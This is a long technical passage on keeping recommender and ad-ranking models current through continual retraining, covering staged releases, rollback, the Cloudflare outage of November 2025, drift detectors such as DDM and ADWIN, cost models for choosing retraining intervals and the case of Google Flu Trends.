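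Anil and colleagues are warier of warm-starting each new model from the last, because a neural network can settle on many different solutions. They found that training the same deep network twice on the same data could give predictions that differed by as much as 20%. Warm-starting might reduce these differences, but they warn that it can anchor the model to a bad solution. They preferred smoother activation functions, the simple curves applied between a network's layers, which brought the differences below 10% and slightly improved accuracy.

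Research outside advertising supports the worry. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2020) found that image classifiers trained first on part of the data and then on all of it did worse on new images than classifiers trained on all of it from the start, even though both fitted the training data about equally well. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained on long sequences of tasks gradually lost their ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. Resetting a few little-used units at a time prevented this. A click stream differs from both settings because new embedding rows keep arriving with fresh values. The dense weights are not renewed this way, so a production team should expect the problem there.

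A full retrain is hardest to avoid when engineers change the model's architecture, because the old weights no longer fit. In *DIET*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the model in service has learned from the whole history, so a new design trained only on recent data can't match it, even if the design is better. They estimate that training a recommender with a billion dense weights on six months of data would take about 60 million GPU-hours. That is probably much too high, since it assumes some 2,000 operations per weight for each example, but the problem remains with a lower figure. Their remedy is a synthetic dataset, 1–2% of the original size, that they update along with the stream. Competing designs trained on it rank in much the same order as they do on the full data.

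### Updating large generative recommenders

Generative recommenders produce the next item as a sequence of tokens, as a language model produces words, so their updates are a closer precedent for language models. These updates also take a lot of compute. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) reports 2 trillion tokens of user behaviour in each training cycle, about as many as a major language model is trained on, and the cycle has to run again at every refresh.

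The online shop in *TBGRecall* compared its partial daily updates with full ones and with ordinary training. It measured the hit rate, which is the share of tests in which the right item was among the 4,000 that the model retrieved.

| Training method | GPUs | Time to train on one day of data | Newest day included | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 128 | 5 days | No | 23.76% |
| Full daily update | 1,280 | 16 hours | Yes | 29.76% |
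| Partial daily update | 128 | 11 hours | Yes | 29.45% |

The partial update achieved 95% of the gain with about 7% of the GPU-hours. Ordinary training did badly because its model went into service ten days late.

A Spotify study, *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), found that leaving out data reduced accuracy much more. It continued training a model every six months on music and podcast histories. Compared with using all the new data, updates on a random 20% recovered only 38% of the accuracy lost to drift after one year, and 42% after three. The sample had only about 10,000 users, so a fifth of it was very little data, which may explain part of the loss. The best method for choosing the 20% recovered 72% and 78%. It picked histories whose gradients resembled those of recent listeners, while avoiding near-duplicates.

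These results don't measure what the updates erase. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that in *KuaiRecV2*, using 30 days of records from 124,000 users of Kuaishou's video app. They trained a model with half a billion weights on each new day's data, starting from the previous day's weights, and retested it on the first day's data after each update. Its score on that data fell from 39.09 after the first day to 17.89 after the second and 0.19 after the seventh. When they penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data, the score after the seventh day was 0.20. Replaying 5% of the old data worked better, but the score still fell to 3.20.

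For a recommender, this may matter less than it seems. The benchmark offers only videos from the past seven days, so by the end of the week most of the first day's videos could no longer be recommended. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-Based Generative Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a recommender has no reason to predict past preferences, that outdated ones can even do harm, and that only lasting tastes are worth preserving. A language model is different because people will still want it to do the arithmetic it learned last year.

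Yoo and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama language model on Amazon reviews in time order. They froze its original weights and trained only an adapter, a set of small matrices whose product the program adds to the large ones. Each update started from the previous adapter and included a penalty for moving away from it. For a squared-distance penalty they show that, approximately and along any one direction, the result is a weighted average:

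new value = s/(s + λ) · (best value for the new data) + λ/(s + λ) · (old value)

Here *s* measures how strongly the new data constrain the weights in that direction. If *s* is nine times λ, the weights move 90% of the way to the new optimum. If *s* is zero, they stay where they were, so a preference that no user showed this month can survive the update.

The squared-distance penalty was often no better than a plain warm start. A version that preserved the relative sizes of the numbers within each small matrix beat the plain warm start by 3.71% on average, and it helped both new users and users who returned after a long absence. On the books dataset, most of the benefit came from updating at all. The share of tests with the right item in the top five rose from 2.58% without updates to 4.48% with a plain warm start, and the penalty added nothing to that. The updates worked best at 5–10% of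 the learning rate used in the first round of training, and overfitted at the full rate.

Li and colleagues also tried updating their model with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on clicks, likes and other reactions. From day 20, they trained one version only with reinforcement learning, and another first on the day's clicks in the ordinary way and then on the reward. Reinforcement learning alone improved the scores on day 20, but they fell sharply on day 21, when the pool of videos changed. The combined version handled the change. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen or weaken what a model already produces. A model that almost never suggests a new video gets almost no reward for it, even if people would like it, while ordinary training on the day's clicks gives the model direct examples of the new video.

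## How an update is checked, released and withdrawn

A good score on last week's data is weak evidence of how a model will perform after two more days of updates, as Twitter found when one of its corrections for late clicks diverged. Companies that retrain continually therefore keep testing the model on the data stream, check its inputs, try it on a small share of users, and test it again after release.

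### Scoring each example before training on it

The test that takes the least computation is progressive validation, in which the training program saves the model's prediction for each example and compares it with the label. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to score each example before training on it anyway. McMahan and colleagues used this method at Google instead of a separate test set, and added up the errors every hour. The model is always tested on data newer than anything it has trained on, as it is when it answers real queries. Because no data has to be set aside, every example can be used for testing, so engineers can detect the very small improvements that matter at Google's scale.

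The score itself is hard to interpret, though. One of Google's measures was log loss, which for a single example is

loss = −y · ln p − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

A model that always predicts the true click rate has an average loss of 0.098 when that rate is 2% and 0.168 when it is 4%. So if the click rate rises from 2% in the morning to 4% in the evening, the model's loss rises by 71% even though its predictions are still exactly right.

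Google's engineers therefore looked only at the percentage difference between a new model and a baseline model on exactly the same examples. Suppose the baseline's loss is 0.1000 in the morning and 0.1710 in the evening, and the new model's is 0.0990 and 0.1693. The new model is about 1% better both times. Comparing its evening loss with the baseline's morning loss would make it look 69% worse.

An average over all users can also hide harm to some of them. If a new model reduces errors by 0.5% in countries with 90% of the traffic and increases them by 3% in the rest, errors still fall by 0.15% overall. Google broke its results down by country, query topic and page layout. There were hundreds of possible breakdowns, so the engineers built a tool that displayed them as coloured cells, where the colour showed the difference from the baseline and the width showed the amount of traffic. Making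 so many comparisons produces false alarms. With 200 slices and the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten will look unusual by chance.

Progressive validation cannot reveal an error in the training stream, because it takes its features and labels from that stream. If a fault in the joining program lost half of all clicks, the model would soon learn to predict half the true click rate, and its predictions would match the faulty labels. A feature that leaked information from the future would produce an excellent score. The test also scores the newest copy of the weights, while users may be served by an older one.

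### Checking the inputs

Some of these faults are easier to find by testing the data directly. Google had thousands of input signals, such as the words in an ad or the user's country, and hundreds of active models that used them. A signal could have several versions, and teams often used signals they hadn't written. McMahan and colleagues describe a central index that recorded which models used which signals. The system could automatically test new signals and add them to an approved list, and when engineers retired a signal, they could find every model that still depended on it. Google also checked each model's configuration before training to avoid wasting computation on a model it could never use.

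Such tests can find a missing column, a retired signal or a country code in the wrong format. They are much worse at finding a value that is plausible but wrong, such as a count of shoe pages looked up an hour too late.

### From a copy of the traffic to a share of the users

A new model can then go through shadow testing, a trial run that doesn't affect users. The servers send the new model a copy of each live request and log its prediction, while the old model continues to answer the user. Engineers can see whether the new model crashes, responds too slowly, receives features that differ from those in training, or makes very different predictions from the old one. They can't see how users would react to its predictions, because users never see them.

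For that, the company has to release the model to real users, usually starting with 1% of traffic or less. How much a small release can reveal depends on the size of the problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 · p · (1 − p) / d²

showings, where *p* is the normal click rate. Suppose a service shows 100 million items a day, *p* is 2%, and each group gets 1% of the traffic.

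| Fall in click rate | Showings needed in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | 3,100 | 5 minutes |
| From 2% to 1.8% | 78,000 | 2 hours |
| From 2% to 1.98% | 7.8 million | 8 days |

Real tests need more data than this because one person produces many showings, which aren't independent. Even so, the table shows why a small release protects well against disasters but measures quality poorly. Larger groups shorten the wait but expose more people to a bad model.

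A model that updates every hour goes through almost 200 versions in eight days, so a company can't run a full A/B test on each. Instead, it tests changes to the updating procedure, such as a new architecture or learning rate, while the models in both groups continue to train. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of this kind at Tencent, the Chinese company that runs WeChat. Engineers made two copies of a model that ranks short videos, and each copy served and trained on its own 1% of the traffic. Such a test can show that a procedure produces good updates on average, but not that a particular update is good.

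Small losses can also accumulate. If each of 100 updates makes a service 0.05% worse, no single test is likely to show it, but together they make the service 4.9% worse. Some companies therefore leave a small share of users on an older version for months and compare them with everyone else. But the older model also goes stale, so part of the difference comes from its age. If the company keeps retraining the older model, it may pick up the same faults as the current one.

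### Getting new weights to the servers

A model that has passed its tests still has to reach the machines that answer users, and this is slow for large models. @Scale (2025), an account of Meta's engineering, describes a simple method in which each prediction server stops answering requests, loads the new model and resumes, while spare machines handle its share of the traffic. When Meta used this method, an update took about three to six hours to arrive.

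ByteDance updates its models too often to load a complete second copy beside the one in use, which would also double the memory required. Liu and colleagues explain that the training system instead lists the identifiers whose embedding rows have changed since the last transfer. Every few minutes it sends only those rows, and the serving machines replace them while still answering requests. If 100,000 rows change in a minute and each has 1,024 four-byte numbers, the transfer is about 400 MB, roughly a ten-thousandth of a four-terabyte model.

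Users get predictions from rows that are minutes old and dense weights that may be almost a day old. That exact combination has never been tested, but Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss. Meta's *QuickUpdate* (2024) takes a related approach, sending the most important changes first and a full update only occasionally. This cut the required bandwidth more than 13-fold, with accuracy comparable to a completely fresh model's.

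ByteDance saves a full snapshot of its training machines only once a day, so a machine that fails loses up to a day of updates. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 machines share the model and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on any given day, one fails about every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly across the machines, each failure loses one day of feedback from 15,000 users. That loss is small, but returning to a snapshot after a harmful update would lose much more. The bad update would affect the whole model, so the company would have to give up as much as a day of learning from every user.

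### Ekko: release first, then watch

Tencent's Ekko is even faster, partly because it skips validation. Systems of this type usually save a checkpoint, validate it on recorded data and broadcast it to every data centre. In a test with ten data centres, broadcasting a 113 GB model took more than 29 minutes. Ekko skips all three steps. Its training servers change the weights directly, and the servers in all data centres regularly poll one another for changed weights. They transfer only the latest value of each weight, so a popular video's row may change fifty times between two exchanges but be sent only once.

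This works because few weights change at a time. In one of Tencent's most frequently updated models, 4.3% of the weights changed within ten minutes and about 10% within an hour. By 2022, Ekko had been running for more than a year. It handled 40 terabytes of models on 4,600 servers in six data centres and served over a billion users a day. An update reached every data centre in 2.4 seconds on average.

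When the network is too busy for all updates, Ekko sends the most important ones first. It ranks each change to a weight by

priority = (size + newness) × the model's share of requests

The size of an update is the gradient divided by the average size of recent gradients, so that updates from different models are comparable. Newly created weights get a high priority because the system can't recommend a video that has no weights yet. Tencent tested the priorities by cutting the bandwidth for updates by 92%. Without them, the number of recommended videos less than an hour old fell by 2.32%.

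Ekko doesn't validate updates before releasing them, so a bad one can reach users within seconds. Updates from a few seconds of data are noisy, and some make the model worse. Ekko runs a second copy of each model as a baseline, which serves less than 1% of the traffic and trains on data several minutes older than the main model's. A monitoring program compares the two on measures such as viewing time and clicks. It classifies the main model as healthy, corrupted or uncertain, and acts only after monitoring it long enough for a reliable classification.

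If the model is corrupted, the program sends users to another healthy model and stops training. Ekko also has a few "witness" servers, which receive every update but hold it in a log for a while before adding it to their stored copy, so that copy still has the weights from before the damage. The witness servers find the weights that differ from the current ones and write the old values back, with higher version numbers so that the other servers accept them as the latest. The restored model then gets a small amount of traffic, and training resumes when its metrics return to normal.

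In a test, returning a model to its state one minute earlier took 6.4 seconds, compared with 1,157 seconds for reloading the whole model from a checkpoint. Neither figure includes the time spent collecting the measurements or waiting for the servers to agree on the current weights. Sima and colleagues don't report how long detection takes, but it probably accounts for most of the time that users spend with a bad model. By the arithmetic in the table, a 1% baseline group could reveal a halved click rate within minutes, but a slight decline would take days to detect.

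A baseline only a few minutes behind the live model is also bad at revealing slow damage. If corrupted data gradually lowered the quality of recommendations over a week, both models would get worse together and the difference between them would stay small. A comparison group that is months old would show the decline but couldn't identify the update that caused it. After a rollback, the model will learn from the bad data again if it is still arriving when training resumes.

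### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Besides making a model's predictions worse, an update can break the software around the model. This happened at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot, and websites can block requests based on the score. The model reads a file that lists its features. To respond to new bots, Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network.

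Cloudflare (2025) explained the failure the same day. At 11:05 UTC, its engineers had changed the permissions on the database that produced the file. The query that built the list looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. Before the change, it returned columns from only one database. Afterward, it also returned columns from a second database that held the underlying data, so the file filled up with duplicates.

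The software on Cloudflare's machines reserved memory for at most 200 features, which seemed ample because the model used about 60. The new file exceeded that limit. The code that read it couldn't handle the error, so it crashed, and visitors to the affected websites got error pages. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the list must have more than doubled.

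The cause was hard to find because the network kept recovering and then failing again. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, then sent out an old one by hand. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, roughly three hours after the failure began, and everything was normal at 17:06. Cloudflare gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start of the failure, while ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, puts it at about 11:30.

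Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but every request got a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away many real visitors. A test for crashes alone would have missed this.

The accuracy tests described above would not have helped either, because the model was fine. Checking the file's length would have prevented the outage, as would sending the file to 1% of the machines first. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, explains that new versions of its software already went first to employees, then to free users and then to more customers, with automatic reversal if anything looked wrong. But the feature file counted as configuration, which went to the whole network within seconds. The plan followed a second outage, on 5 December, when another instant configuration change affected 28% of the applications on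 Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

Ten years earlier, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had warned about this type of problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argued that a useful predictor is quick to build but very expensive to maintain. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in software create later, which grows until someone deals with it. Seven of the paper's ten authors had also worked on Google's 2013 ad-click paper. Software Engineering Daily headed its 2015 interview with Sculley, *Machine Learning and Technical Debt with D. Sculley Holiday Repeat*, with the slogan "Changing anything changes everything." The paper's list of risks includes data dependencies, configuration problems and undeclared consumers, which are programs that use another system's output without its owners knowing. All three fit the outage reasonably well.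 The bot model depended on an unstated assumption about a database, and a sensible change to that database's permissions broke it.

Cloudflare finished its repairs in spring 2026. According to Cloudflare, most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic monitoring and rollback. If a new feature file is unreadable, the software keeps using the old one, and if there is no old one, it lets the traffic through. Cloudflare expects that the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Slower releases give new bots more time, and letting traffic through also lets bots through, but for most websites that is still much better than being offline.

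### When a language model changes the settings

Engineers have usually chosen such configurations by hand, but Meta has begun to give some of that work to a language model. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts a live recommender every three days. Meta first tried it on a video app, where several programs each suggest videos for a user and the system decides how many each program may contribute. The system doesn't change the recommender's weights or its own.

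In each cycle, ordinary software summarises how well each source's candidates did. The language model reads this summary along with its decisions from the last three cycles and their measured effects. It proposes a change for each source, within a fixed range, and gives a short reason and a level of confidence. If the total exceeds the budget, a conventional optimizer replaces the proposal with the closest one that fits. For instance, if two sources share a budget of 100 and the model proposes 60 and 50, the optimizer returns 55 and 45. The system applies the result to the live service, and an A/B test measures the effect.

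The first round brought a small gain in watch time and no significant change in the number of viewing sessions. In the second, the model changed the budget too much and the result was neutral. After several more cycles, it found a setting that raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% in a test with millions of users, at no extra serving cost. Separate settings for different groups of users raised sessions by 0.23% among new users with little history. On a second service, CORAL set how much computation to spend on each group of users. It saved millions of dollars a year in the first round and 44% more in the second, with no significant change in engagement.

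Gains of this size are respectable for a mature recommender, but it is unclear how much the language model contributed to them. Meta did not compare the model with a simpler program that used the same statistics, and engineers often chose the previous settings in such systems by hand and seldom revised them. The claim that the model's decisions improve with experience rests on three rounds on one service and two on the other, and results got worse in one of the five.

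The system applies its changes without waiting for approval, while a person monitors its decisions and their effects. Meta plans to gradually replace this supervision with automatic safety limits and limits on cost and the size of each change. The budget check and the fixed ranges would prevent something like Cloudflare's oversized file, because the model can't produce a setting outside them. But the excessive change in the second round was within the limits, and only an A/B test showed that it hadn't helped. Each setting also stays in place for only three days, which is too short to see whether people gradually use the service less. If Meta removes the human supervisor, it will still need a long-running comparison group and a rule for when to undo the model's last change after a poor result.

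## Concept drift and the decision when to retrain

Every update uses computation and can go wrong, so a company has a reason to update no more often than necessary. The right interval depends on how much accuracy the model loses between updates.

### How quickly models go stale

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) measured how Facebook's ad-click model performed as it aged. The engineers trained the model on one day of data and tested it, unchanged, on each of the next six days. They scored it by normalized entropy, the model's log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average click rate, so lower is better. The score got worse as the model aged, and they estimated that training daily instead of weekly would improve it by about 1%. The paper's main proposal, feeding the output of decision trees into a logistic regression, improved it by over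 3%. Part of the 1% may come from differences between days of the week rather than the model's age, because every test day fell on a different weekday from the training day.

In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly their ad-ranking model goes stale by comparing it with the existing production system on the same test days. They froze the model's weights and left gaps of zero to four days between the last training example and the test. Users' click histories stayed up to date, so only the weights aged. The model's advantage over the production system, about 0.8% in normalized entropy, shrank by roughly 0.05 percentage points a day. At that rate it would disappear in 16 days, though four days of measurements can't show whether the rate would hold. The team now fine-tunes the model every day on the last three days of data. Preparing the data, training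 and releasing the model take time, so the weights are still one to two days behind when they reach users.

The accuracy lost by not retraining can grow faster over time. Iyer and colleagues compared a model they updated daily at Microsoft with one they left unchanged for three months. The updated model reduced prediction error by about 0.5% more than the fixed one midway through, and by close to 1.5% more at the end.

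Weights and cached inputs can also age at different speeds. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Russian search company Yandex in which a large model summarises each user's history in advance and a small one combines the stored summary with recent events. Using five-day-old summaries lowered the company's accuracy measure by 0.38 points, while using a six-month-old model lowered it by 3.40. For comparison, the deployed system had gained 11.7 points on the same measure. Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries often, but they compared five days with six months. Per day, the summaries lost about 0.08 points and the weights about 0.02, so the case for retraining depends on how long each would otherwise go without an update. Yandex recomputes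 a user's summary whenever the user clicks an ad, and everyone else's once a week.

### Where faster updating stops paying

Liu and colleagues at ByteDance tested shorter intervals between updates in a simulation. They trained a click model on the first five days of a seven-day public ad dataset from Criteo, then split the last two days into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces. The model scored each piece before training on it, as it would in production. With 10 pieces, the model was updated about every five hours.

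| Interval between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Shortening the interval from five hours to one added 0.12 points. Halving it to 30 minutes added another 0.02, not much more than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but on this dataset a one-hour interval gave nearly all the benefit. The advice may suit a video app better, since new videos appear every minute. The effect was much larger in a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, where online training raised AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each day of the test. A 16% rise would take an AUC of 0.70 to 0.81. The paper doesn't give the age of the batch model, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from freshness.

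Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that an hour without updates lowered AUC by between 0.19% and 2.24% on three datasets, compared with updating every ten minutes. The largest drop was on what appears to be the same Criteo data that Liu and colleagues used, but Liu and colleagues found that two days without updates lowered AUC by less than 0.4 points. A likely reason for the difference is that Yu and colleagues started from a checkpoint of the first day, so each update also gave an undertrained model more data. In such experiments, the benefit of more examples can be mistaken for the benefit of newer ones.

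Network bandwidth also limits how often a model can be updated. Yu and colleagues calculate that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit link takes over 26 minutes. In one of their tests, sending the changed rows every five minutes required more than 60 minutes of transmission per hour, so the updates could never catch up. Their own system trains small corrections directly on the serving machines, and this took three to five minutes per hour.

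Some models lose little accuracy without frequent retraining. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) tested several forecasting methods on two collections of sales data. For every method except CatBoost, which is based on decision trees, accuracy hardly depended on how often the researchers retrained the model. This is probably partly because such forecasts normally take recent sales as an input, so they can follow a rise in demand without any change to the weights.

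### Two ways to detect drift

Instead of measuring staleness in advance, a company can watch for drift and retrain when it appears. A common detector is DDM, short for Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It tracks the share of wrong predictions, *p*, and the uncertainty of that share after *n* cases:

s = √(p · (1 − p) / n)

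After each case, the program does the following:

1. It updates *p* and *s*, and remembers their values from the moment when p + s was lowest. These are the best *p* and the best *s*.
2. If p + s rises above the best *p* plus twice the best *s*, it issues a warning and starts saving new cases.
3. If p + s rises above the best *p* plus three times the best *s*, it raises an alarm. Engineers or an automatic job then train a new model on the saved cases, and the counts start again from zero.
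4. If p + s falls back below the warning level first, it discards the saved cases.

Suppose the model got 10% of its first 1,000 cases wrong, and this was its best point. Then *s* is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, which puts the warning level at 11.9% and the alarm level at 12.8%. If the model then starts getting 20% of new cases wrong, the running error rises slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 cases. The warning comes after about 106 new cases. The alarm comes after about 240, when the running error has reached 11.9% and adding the current *s* of 0.9 points brings the total to the alarm level. The new model would have only the 130 or so cases saved between the warning and the alarm to train on, which may be enough for a very small model but is far too few for a large one.

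A long history makes DDM slower to detect a change. If the model had already handled 100,000 cases with 10% errors, the same change would take about 1,900 new cases to trigger an alarm.

ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids this by discarding old cases. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. In the basic version, with *n₀* cases in the older part, *n₁* in the newer and *n* in total, the threshold is

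ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

The constant δ limits the chance of a false alarm. With δ at 0.002 and 1,000 cases in each part, *m* is 500 and the threshold is 12.3 percentage points, so ADWIN would miss an increase in the error rate from 10% to 20%. With 10,000 cases in each part, the threshold falls to 4.2 points, and an increase from 10% to 15% would trigger the alarm. While the error rate is stable, the window grows, so ADWIN can detect smaller changes. Practical versions use a somewhat tighter threshold that accounts for how much the errors vary.

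### Why detectors need labels

Both methods count errors, so they need to know the correct answers. If cardholders take six weeks to dispute a payment, a detector can't react to a new kind of fraud any sooner. Even responses to ads often arrive late, according to Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019). A longer delay can also look like drift, because it changes the error rate even if the same people eventually buy. The usual evening rise in click rates could set off a false alarm too, unless the detector compares the model with a baseline on the same traffic, as Google did.

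Monitoring the inputs alone requires no labels, so it can reveal a missing feature or a sudden influx of users from a new country within minutes. It can't reveal a change in what people do when their inputs stay the same, such as the news reader losing interest in football. And many changes in inputs do no harm. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined a public dataset of 590,000 card transactions with 428 features. A standard statistical test detected changes in 190 of the features between the first and second halves, but the model's accuracy did not consistently fall. In samples this large, tiny differences are statistically significant. If the test used all the transactions, a gap of half a percentage point between a feature's two cumulative distributions would have been enough to count as a change.

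### Schedules against triggers

Most companies seem to retrain on a schedule. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, whose teams retrained at intervals from an hour to several months. None described a systematic way to choose the interval. A schedule is simple, but it can still fail. *Look Before You Launch* describes a nightly run whose 30-day training window is set relative to the date of the run, because a fixed start date would eventually make the run look for records that the company had already deleted.

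Dasari compared schedules with triggers in 3,933 simulated runs, using a simple linear classifier. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrains, and the old model stayed in use while a new one trained. One policy spread the retrains evenly over the run, another retrained when the recent error rate crossed a threshold, and a third retrained when ADWIN, a drift detector, found a change. When the classifier also learned from every new case, none of the policies was meaningfully better than never retraining. When it stayed frozen between retrains, the schedule beat both triggers after sudden and gradual changes, by 9 to 16 percentage points on artificial data. The triggers did better only when the data alternated between two states.

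The comparison is probably unfair to triggers. The classifier's normal error rate was 23.8%, and the threshold policy retrained when the error over the last 200 cases passed 27%. An error rate measured on 200 cases has a standard deviation of 3 points, so chance alone would often push it past the threshold, and the policy did use most of its retraining budget before anything had changed. ADWIN's window seems to have been limited to 500 cases. Under the basic formula, the error rates of two halves of 250 would have to differ by about 23 points for ADWIN to detect a change, which would explain why it missed gradual drift. Dasari also chose these settings on one kind of drift and used them on all three. However, the comparison favored triggers in assuming that the correct label followed each prediction immediately, and they would have done even worse with late labels.

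The simulations also showed that a retraining schedule can be too tight for the system to keep up with. With 20 retrains planned over 10,000 cases, one was due every 500, but in the high-latency runs a retrain took 520 cases to finish. Each was still running when the next was due, so the system skipped every second one and did only half of the planned retrains.

### Putting a price on staleness

Neither a schedule nor a detector takes account of what retraining costs. A simple rule does. Suppose each retrain costs *R* dollars, and the loss from staleness grows by *c* dollars a day each day, so that it is *c* on the first day, 2*c* on the second, and so on. If the company retrains every *T* days, the staleness loss over one interval is approximately cT²/2. Dividing both costs by *T* gives the average cost per day:

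R/T + cT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is lowest where its slope is zero, which means R/T² = c/2, and so

T = √(2R/c)

If retraining costs $5,000 and the daily loss from staleness grows by $100 each day, *T* is √100, or 10 days. The company then averages $500 a day in retraining costs and $500 a day in losses from staleness. Inventory managers use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at once.

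Small mistakes in the interval cost little. Retraining every 5 days or every 20 costs $1,250 a day, compared with $1,000 at the best interval, but retraining every day costs $5,050. Because the best interval is proportional to the square root of the retraining cost *R*, making retraining a hundred times cheaper shortens the interval only by a factor of ten. If each release has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 failure, *R* rises by $1,000 and the best interval lengthens by about one day.

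Each day of delay between the last training data and the release adds *c* dollars to the daily cost, whatever the retraining interval. A two-day delay therefore costs this company $200 a day but leaves the best interval at 10 days, so retraining more often would not be a good way to make up for the delay.

The weak point is the assumption that the loss grows steadily. Ploshkin and colleagues found roughly linear growth over four days, but Microsoft's loss seems to have accelerated, and a sudden event can cause the whole loss at once. To measure *c*, a company has to keep some old checkpoints, compare them with the current model on live traffic, and convert the difference into money.

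Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) replace the straight line with a forecast in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. Their objective sums the model's error rate over all periods and adds α for each retrain, where α is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of getting every case in one period wrong. If a fraud team checks 10,000 payments a week, each mistake costs $20 and a retrain costs $20,000, then α is 0.1. A retrain pays for itself if it reduces the error rate by 2 percentage points for more than five weeks.

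They also prove an upper limit on the number of retrains worth doing. If training on one more period of data changes the error rate by at most *L*, the best plan for *T* periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrains. With α at 0.1, *L* at 0.2 percentage points and eight periods, the limit is 0.9, so the company should never retrain. A direct calculation for the fourth period gives the same answer. Retraining then would save at most 0.8 points in each of the five remaining periods, or 4 points in total, which is less than the 10 points needed to justify it.

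When retraining might be worthwhile, the method uses the accuracy of a handful of past models on later data. A small regression predicts how accurate existing and future models will be, based mainly on when each was trained and how old it will be. The method then estimates a range of total costs for retraining now and another for waiting. It retrains if the 95th percentile, the pessimistic end of the range, is lower for retraining than for waiting.

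Results on a dataset of Australian electricity prices show how much the cost matters. The first row is a plan made with perfect knowledge of the future. CARA, an earlier cost-aware method by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, estimates how badly the old model does on new data.

| Method | Retrains at α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrains at α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
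| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |

ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases because it can't take the cost of retraining into account. Regol and colleagues criticise such detectors for retraining far too often when the cost is high, and the left half of the table supports this. The right half shows that they retrain too rarely when the cost is low. Regol and colleagues' own method did well when the cost was high, but retrained less than half as often as it should have when the cost was low. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, sometimes by tiny margins, and CARA had the lowest on the seventh. The method also needs past models to learn from, and it would fail on an event unlike any in their history.

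### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched a service that used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), came out about two weeks late, so a same-day estimate would have been valuable. But the service missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that the service's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

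"The Parable of Google Flu" attributes Google Flu Trends' overestimates to two causes. First, Google had selected its search terms from 50 million candidates by fitting them to only 1,152 data points, which makes it easy to pick terms that match by chance, including some that were just popular in winter. Second, Google had changed its search engine to suggest related searches, and later to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased the number of flu searches without any increase in flu. Google itself said that heavy news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu.

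Retraining more often would have helped a great deal, whichever explanation is right. Google revised the model in 2009 and then left it largely alone until late 2013. Official figures arrived every week during that time, and the errors almost always had the same sign, so even a crude correction based on recent errors would have removed much of the problem. Lazer and colleagues found an average error of 0.486 for Google's estimates, 0.311 for a projection from the delayed official figures alone, and 0.232 for a combination of the two with regular recalibration. Retraining could not have made the badly chosen search terms meaningful, though, and a change to the search engine would still have distorted the estimates for the two weeks or so before new figures came in.

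### The spring of 2020

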